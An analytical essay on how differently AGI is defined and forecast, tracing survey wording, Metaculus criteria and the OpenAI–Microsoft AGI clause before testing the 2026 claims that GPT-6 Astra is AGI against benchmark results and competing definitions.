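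In AI Impacts' next survey, published in September 2026, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. That five-year shift is small compared with the 69-year gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" in 2023. Respondents may not realize how much the wording affects their answers. Of 671 who compared their own view with the typical AI researcher's in 2023, 44 per cent thought they disagreed "not much" about when HLMI would exist, and only 10 per cent "a lot".

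The required coverage, c, can also move a forecast date by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5 per cent of them and would manage 60 per cent in ten years. The median forecast gave even odds of reaching 90 per cent within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50, twice as long. Since 60, 90 and 99 per cent all count as "most" tasks, a definition that requires only "most" could be met in 2028, 2043 or 2068 on these forecasts.

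### A definition with few blanks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that settles nearly everything OpenAI's charter leaves open. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, in April and May 2026. Its definition has these parts:

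- Tasks, T: the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- Reference population, H: professionals in each occupation, at their 2025 level of performance.
- Level, p: the 90th percentile.
- Coverage, c: at least 90 per cent of those tasks, in every such occupation.
- Conditions: the system is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

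Because human performance is fixed at its 2025 level, the standard doesn't rise as people get better at working with AI. The coverage is stricter than the 90 per cent figure suggests, because a system that fell short of the standard in even one non-physical occupation would fail.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

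The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports can easily drop by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". Taken as one person's forecast, the medians give a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point is about halfway between the 50 per cent date (2050) and the 75 per cent date (2065), so the unconditional median is roughly 2057.

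The forecasts also concern what panelists will agree to, and a panel may hesitate over a system that meets the definition or accept one that doesn't. Still, a majority is harder to sway than one person. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance by 2050. Their successors in 2026 gave about 40 per cent by 2047. Faster progress in AI probably explains some of the increase, but nobody can tell how much, because the judge and the definition both changed between the two questions.

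The institute also gives a less precise definition in a footnote, which describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best worker in an occupation is well above its 90th percentile, and the footnote doesn't put a number on "vast majority". Anyone who quotes the footnote alongside the 2050 forecast is therefore applying the forecast to a different system.

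The institute's date of 2050 and AI Impacts' date of 2047 are close but use different definitions, neither of which is simply stricter than the other. A system that does every office job better than nearly all professionals, but costs three times as much as they do and can't do physical work, meets the institute's definition and fails AI Impacts' on both counts. A cheap machine that slightly outperforms the ordinary worker at every task, including physical ones, could meet AI Impacts' definition, if "human workers" means typical ones, and still fail the institute's.

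Forecasts based on a published measurement can be proved wrong much sooner than forecasts of AGI. The same panel predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December. METR's measure covers only software, however.

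### Tests that define a forecasting question

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, replaces percentiles of professionals with named tests. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI system opened in January 2020. To meet its resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it, a single system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

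1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for chatbots that converse in text.
2. Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. This tests common sense by asking, for example, what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, by reading images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
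4. Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", for instance able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, so a developer cannot meet the definition by tying four separate programs together.

Metaculus has a harder question about the "first general AI system", whose criteria only some people could meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, reproduces them. A single system must:

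1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to catch the machine out with difficult questions.
2. Assemble a detailed model car from human-readable instructions, given a suitable robot body.
3. Average 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects by Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75 per cent in every subject.
4. Solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

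In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The second date had moved by only a month since March, when the Longterm Wiki's copy of the question showed September 2032.

A system could meet either set of criteria without being what people hope for or fear from AGI. The four easier tests don't involve managing a project or learning a job over several months, and a machine that passes them may be able to do little else, much as a chess program can do little but play chess. A developer could also train one model on exactly these tests to settle the question, and the rule about unified systems wouldn't prevent it.

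Metaculus has changed its name for a system that passes the same four tests. An early version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called such a system "an artificial general intelligence", although it described the tests as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about parity with humans. The later title uses "weakly general AI" instead, which makes it harder to report a pass as the arrival of AGI. However, the web address of the harder question still refers to the date of artificial general intelligence.

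Bettors also have doubts about the harder question. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, they bet on whether the system that eventually meets those criteria will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. In April 2026, their bets implied a 76 per cent chance that it won't be. Very little play money was at stake and one person will decide the result, so the figure is better evidence of what a few people suspect than of how good the criteria are.

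A precise criterion can also keep a question open after the ability it was meant to test has become common. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that Metaculus gives for the 75th percentile in 2016. But training data drawn from much of the public internet very probably includes more than ten SAT exams. Training newer models on even more text improves their mathematics but makes them less likely to meet the limit on SAT exams in the training data.

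The Turing test is out of date in another way, because organizers last held the Loebner contest in 2019. Someone therefore has to decide whether another trial, such as the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 did well, is "of the type" that would have won the silver prize. Companies also have little commercial reason to test a new model on Montezuma's Revenge, a game from 1984, under a limit on hours of play. One bettor in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

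Errors in MMLU could prevent the harder question from resolving. In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked, including wrong answers in the key and badly worded questions. If the key is wrong on more than a quarter of the questions in any subject, a system that knows all the right answers can't score 75 per cent in that subject.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved further into the future while AI has improved. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027 on 31 August 2025, October 2027 two months later, and August 2028 by late July 2026. The forecast date was pushed back 16 months over those 11 months.

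Forecasters seem to have become slightly more confident that the question would close soon, even though their median date moved later. In August 2025, they gave a 25 per cent chance that a system would meet the criteria by 9 January 2026, 50 per cent by 19 April 2027 and 75 per cent by 5 June 2030. When the early dates pass without a result, the probability placed on them has to move to later ones. If one spreads the probability evenly between the published dates, about 36 per cent of the August forecast fell before late July 2026. Ruling out those dates alone would have moved the median to about the middle of 2029, when half of the remaining 64 per cent is used up. The actual median was almost a year earlier.

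Even with four named tests, resolving the question may require judgement. Under the early version's rules, Metaculus can accept a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. A company that wanted publicity could therefore try to get the question resolved without running the tests, although its statement would have to convince people with money or reputation at stake.

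### A licence that ended with AGI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft but kept AGI out of the deal. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

OpenAI publicly announced that an AGI would master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. Its contract with Microsoft instead uses the charter's definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A system that did most paid work slightly better than current workers, but did not reach world-expert level in any field, could have ended Microsoft's rights under the contract without meeting the announced definition.

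The contract became public in spring 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accused of breaking its charitable mission. The court said little about the definition. According to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and limited the evidence to whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

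Because the charter left parts of its definition open, much depended on who could declare AGI. Until October 2025, only OpenAI could do so, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. A declaration would let OpenAI take back control of its most valuable technology, so OpenAI had a clear interest in making one early and Microsoft had an equally clear interest in delaying it. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so it had reason to avoid a claim that Microsoft would fight in court.

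Fortune's summary loosens the definition. It describes AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". The charter doesn't restrict the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires the system to outperform people. Someone relying on Fortune's version would therefore expect Microsoft's rights to end sooner than someone who had read the contract.

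In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a much more specific test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, which documents put at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the same report as two conditions, under which the systems must outperform people at most economically valuable work and also be able to generate the $100 billion.

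Applying the quoted wording requires a forecast, because it refers to the profits systems are *able* to earn, not just profits already earned, which accountants can add up. The test also doesn't measure general ability. If profit were the only condition, a chatbot no better than today's could pass by attracting enough subscribers, while a far more capable system sold at cost might never pass. Adding the charter's wording would exclude the chatbot but bring back the terms the charter leaves undefined.

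The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test based on profits already earned would have delayed any declaration of AGI for years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning papers from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion. That target was Microsoft's alone, while the $100 billion covered the earliest investors together, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that by the time OpenAI could declare AGI, Microsoft would have made, or could expect to make, much of the return it wanted.

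On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced nearly identical terms under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which had previously been the sole judge. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, its Azure cloud would remain the only one to offer OpenAI's models to outside developers, and the revenue-sharing agreement would continue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived.

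The companies did not disclose the panel's members or the definition it would apply. In February 2026, they announced that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, again without publishing it. The panel made it possible to contest a declaration of AGI, but outsiders could not predict its verdict. It protected Microsoft against a premature claim, but under the published terms it could not act until OpenAI declared AGI, even if OpenAI had already built it.

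A late declaration no longer suited Microsoft in every way. The new terms allowed it to pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power. The companies described these limits as far above the computing power then used to train leading models, so they probably mattered little at first. OpenAI still had reason to want an early declaration, which would end the share of revenue it owed Microsoft, though it might also have ended the share Microsoft paid OpenAI.

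On 27 April 2026, the companies replaced the most important of these conditions with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

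The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, "as far as I can tell". That is clearly right for the payments and the exclusive licence. But the published terms don't cover Microsoft's access to research methods, so the panel could in principle still matter there.

The 2030 date is easy to verify, and neither company can bring it forward by choosing a different benchmark. Under these terms, OpenAI could call GPT-6 Astra AGI in September 2026 without ending its payments to Microsoft. Ending the payments was therefore no longer a reason to declare AGI early, but OpenAI still had an interest in attracting customers and investors.

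## Testing the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did not formally declare GPT-6 Astra to be AGI when it released the model on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, came close, and three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said outright that AGI had arrived. Neither said which definition he meant, so anyone checking the claim had to choose one and then look for evidence.

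### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

Both men had made related claims that spring. Brockman said, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there", which R&D World, a trade publication for researchers, took as an estimate of how close AGI was. He expected AGI "within the next couple years" and said it would still be jagged but would manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he also said that the debate about how far text models could go was over, because they would reach AGI.

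Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that he thought AGI already existed, but his standard was modest. According to R&D World, he was thinking of an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, which is popular for a while and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "0%". One merit of this standard is that people can look up what an app sold for, though they would have to agree on how much of the work the agent did alone. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in the essay *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), recalls that Huang used a different standard in 2024, when he said that within five years machines might pass almost any exam written for people. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the physicist who invented the term had also recently said that AGI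 was here.

At the press briefing for Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

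According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* confirms that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI.

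Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. "Maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model", he said, but somewhere in there OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and did not propose an operational definition of it, though earlier in the interview he had praised Turing for setting aside the question of what "intelligent" means and proposing one.

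In a post on 6 September, Huang wrote more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". According to Wu, he also mentioned the Nvidia systems that had trained Astra and the chips due to come online next. Nvidia has a large stake in whether Astra is AGI, since in September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia hardware. That doesn't make Huang wrong, but his two claims are inconsistent. If AGI existed in March, it could not have arrived with a model released in September. He could have meant something more demanding by AGI the second time, but he didn't say what.

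Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term on a podcast. Information Age reports that he also called it an "irrelevant marketing term", while Wu writes that he only came close to calling it that. He had said much the same in 2025. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not judge Astra against an agreed definition of AGI, though the remarks don't contradict Brockman's belief that AGI is here.

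### What could be 70 to 80 per cent complete?

A percentage of the way to AGI needs a unit and an end point. Brockman gave neither, and his remark could mean several things:

- **A share of tasks.** AI might be able to do 70 to 80 per cent of what an AGI must do. Brockman also said that new models had gone from doing "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". To check this, someone would need the list, and "your tasks" are very different for a programmer and a nurse.
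- **A score.** GPT-5 got 57% on the psychometric scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, so a later model could plausibly have reached 75%. The last points might still take longer than all the others, because they include the ability to store new memories.
- **A share of the time.** OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015. If the years up to April 2026 were 70 to 80 per cent of the wait, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and autumn 2030, which is rather later than "the next couple years".
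- **A degree of belief.** Taken literally, the sentence is about Brockman, who was 70 to 80 per cent of the way to thinking that AGI had arrived.

If Brockman meant tasks or a score, his statements in spring and September imply a gain of 20 to 30 points in about five months. OpenAI could have supported that by running the same tests at both dates, but he cited no such measurement. If he meant his own confidence, it could have risen from 75 to 100 per cent without any change in the machines. Huxiu counts three different answers from OpenAI executives about how far along the company was: that it would reach AGI by the end of the year, that it was 80 per cent of the way there, and that AGI was already a spiritual concept.

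Brockman's forecast in the spring was closer to a definition than his percentage was. He specified the type of work (intellectual work on a computer) and how much of it (almost all). He didn't say whom the system would be compared with or how well it would have to perform, but the forecast is specific enough to compare with OpenAI's own test results for Astra.

### Astra's uneven results

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports dozens of scores. Every figure in this table is OpenAI's own, and each is the model's best score across the settings that control how long it reasons.

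| Test | What it asks | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | Carry out tasks by operating a computer, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic professional and office tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard academic questions written by experts | Not given | 57.2% |
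| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow of many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra solved about 39 in 40 mathematics problems but earned less than half the marks for workflows. If those workflows are typical of what people do on a computer, Astra falls well short of the standard Brockman set in the spring.

The 72.6% score on OSWorld 2.0 is easy to misread because it includes partial credit. A model could get it by finishing nearly three quarters of the tasks and making no progress on the rest, or by getting nearly three quarters of the way through every task and finishing none. An employer would pay for the first model but probably not for the second. The offline set also leaves out tasks that need the internet, which a lot of office work requires.

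On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, guessed that the model would do best where answers can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Wu thinks the scores bear this out, but they do so only roughly. Humanity's Last Exam also has fixed answers, yet Astra scored lower on it than on OSWorld 2.0 and lower than all three Claude models that OpenAI listed. The tests also differ in how hard they were designed to be, which may explain part of the gap between mathematics and workflows.

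None of the five rows includes a score for people. This omission matters little to a customer choosing between two models, but most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. Without a human score on AutomationBench, for example, readers can't tell whether Astra does better or worse than skilled office workers.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* relays Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five figures after publishing the post. OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score it gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so Astra's lead went from about 10 points to 20 and then 15. It also changed Astra's rate of invented answers on an internal test from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which is true but doesn't explain a change of nearly ten. Anka Reuel and Mike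 Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves. They also found that OpenAI did not disclose how many questions the internal test contains. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was more forgiving, saying that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should state what changed whenever they revise a score.

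How much progress Astra represents depends heavily on the measure. Its AutomationBench score is more than twice its predecessor's. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Astra scored 61.2 against its predecessor's 60.9, according to OpenAI's own table. TNW also reports that on a test weighted towards economically valuable tasks, Astra scored roughly 80 points below its predecessor on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means judges comparing the two models' work would prefer the older model's about 61 times in 100. A day after the launch, Artificial Analysis replaced that version of its index with one that used harder tasks, so these figures describe the tests in use at the launch. Still, each figure is a claim about progress that another laboratory could check by repeating the test,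 without first defining AGI.

### Tests that other people had proposed

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which represents the research community that Goertzel helped to found, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had suggested over the years. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins from the fact that neither Huang nor Brockman "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". It adds that the field has no generally accepted test either. The candidates it lists are very different from one another:

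- Conversation and invention: Turing's imitation game, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers can't account for.
- Mental tests: psychometric exams, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where a machine has to solve whatever problems can be set with the objects in a room.
- Work and study: Nilsson's employment test, and the Robot Student Test, in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree.
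- The physical world: the coffee test, robot benchmarks and the crash rates of self-driving cars.
- Adaptation: ARC-AGI, Atari games, and José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's "anytime" test, which generates new interactive environments to suit agents of any speed or ability.
- Agents and overall frameworks: GAIA, which sets tasks for AI assistants, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and DeepMind's levels.

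Of these, only ARC-AGI-3 had a result for Astra from an independent evaluator. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It says that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Nobody could have completed some of these evaluations yet, because earning a degree takes years and Astra had been out for a week.

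A new model can do worse than its predecessor at some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. It is reasonable to expect Astra to hold a conversation as well as an older model, so GPT-4.5's result in the imitation game is a good reason to test Astra, but it doesn't establish how Astra would perform.

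The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped put it into a form a computer can check. If the proof is correct, it will be strong evidence about what OpenAI can build but weak evidence that Astra is AGI.

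One item on the list has an explicit pass mark. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, based on ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies without inventing facts.
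4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

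According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight or more of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus pointed to these criteria when he answered Huang. In a passage copied to the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote on 3 September that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew. Astra has done things that resemble two of them. It plays unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, and it helped to formalize the Navier–Stokes proof. But the tasks require an AI to play "almost any" video game and to formalize arbitrary proofs, and these results cover only small puzzle games and a single proof.

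Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several tasks require more than AGI. The objection is fair for the three tasks that involve prizes, which almost nobody wins. The pass mark doesn't avoid this problem, because only seven tasks have no prize. A system that did all seven perfectly would still fail unless it also produced work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. A pass would be impressive, but a score of seven would not show that a machine lacked general intelligence.

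### Six definitions applied to one model

The table sets the main definitions against what was publicly known about Astra.

| Definition | Result for Astra | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not measured | Astra's results and workers' results on the same broad sample of paid work, without supervision |
| DeepMind's Competent level | Not measured | A benchmark of cognitive tasks, including learning and metacognition, that skilled adults have also taken |
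| Psychometric score of 100% | Not measured | A full score in all ten domains, including memory after 48 hours |
| Skill acquisition | Not measured, apart from one very good result | How much similar practice Astra had in training, and how it learns other kinds of task |
| Employment test | Not met in full | The share of jobs it could do, from an exam or trial for each one |
| General as opposed to narrow | Met | None |

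Astra clearly meets only the last definition, which much older models also met. Agüera y Arcas still holds the view he published in 2023. "We got AGI when we started to have language", he says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, because a model that has learned language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. If he is right, Astra is AGI, but AGI arrived before it.

Astra clearly fails only the employment test. Nilsson's list of jobs includes physical work such as dishwashing and helping roofers, whereas OpenAI released Astra to operate software. It is unknown how many of the office jobs on the list Astra could do. Huxiu mentions an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. Running a shop is much closer to what Nilsson wanted to see than an exam score, but most of those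 months came before Astra's release.

The psychometric score would probably be the easiest gap to fill, because the tests exist and the slowest takes about a week. But the score might depend on how graders treat notes. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when its context window fills up. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory is in a model's weights or on a scratchpad is one of the "details", and that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, such notes might count as an outside tool, and graders who disagreed about this could differ by up to ten points on the same model.

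The best evidence for Astra is on skill acquisition. On ARC-AGI-3 it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize's chart of these actions covers only the levels that Astra completed, and it counts only experience inside the game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much training models need beforehand. He says in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and still learn better, whereas today's models have to take in the whole internet. This is a strong objection to calling Astra an efficient learner, but it doesn't apply to the charter, which sets no condition on how a system acquires its abilities.

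The charter's definition is the hardest to test, and work published since September doesn't test it. In *GDPx*, published in November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark of eleven valuable fields, such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12 per cent. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They expect most early revenue from AI to come from a few sectors, so they think it is a mistake to build a benchmark in proportion to the whole economy. That makes sense for investors, but the charter refers to "most" valuable work, which a sample chosen for being exceptional can't measure. It is also hard to tell from a score of 12 per cent on deliberately difficult tasks whether the model beat the people who do them for a living.

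Forrester, a business research firm, does call Astra "competent" AGI, but it defines "competent" differently from DeepMind. Forrester's competent AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision", carries on with related tasks for days, and can identify gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. A system could therefore meet Forrester's definition while being narrow on DeepMind's grid and too closely supervised to count as AGI under the charter. Readers can check Forrester's claim, unlike Huang's, because Forrester published these conditions in advance, along with a forecast that a system would meet them between 2026 and 2030.

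### Critics of the claim

Most of the critics accepted that Astra was a real advance. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus thought the main unknown was how robust its abilities were, and noted that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had been able to try the model early.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This test is nearly the same as Chollet's standard for AGI, but Walsh didn't give an example of such a task. He also took the claim to be that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Hassabis's definition than to anything Brockman said.

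Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra had not achieved AGI because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's confidence, but without a stable definition, nobody can establish that Astra falls short of AGI either. Huxiu goes further and treats the disagreement itself as proof that AGI isn't here, arguing that the dispute would end once a machine achieved it. But people who use different definitions would still disagree, even about a machine that met one of the strict ones.

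Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. This is an odd objection to calling a system AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would pass most of the definitions in the table. He also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark, which could count against it on a definition that includes invention.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that some independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score on ARC Prize's Standard harness rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. By October, OpenAI had also abandoned plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Outsiders can't run their own tests on an unreleased model, so any claim that it is AGI would rest on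 the developer's word and whatever results it chose to publish.

Brockman said that OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with Astra or a model close to it. A pollster could test this claim without settling what AGI is. The Forecasting Research Institute already relies on the majority view of its panel in a similar way. The pollster would have to specify which group was surveyed, because OpenAI's customers, AI researchers and the general public may give different answers. The pollster would also need to ask what each person means by AGI, because a majority could otherwise say yes for incompatible reasons.
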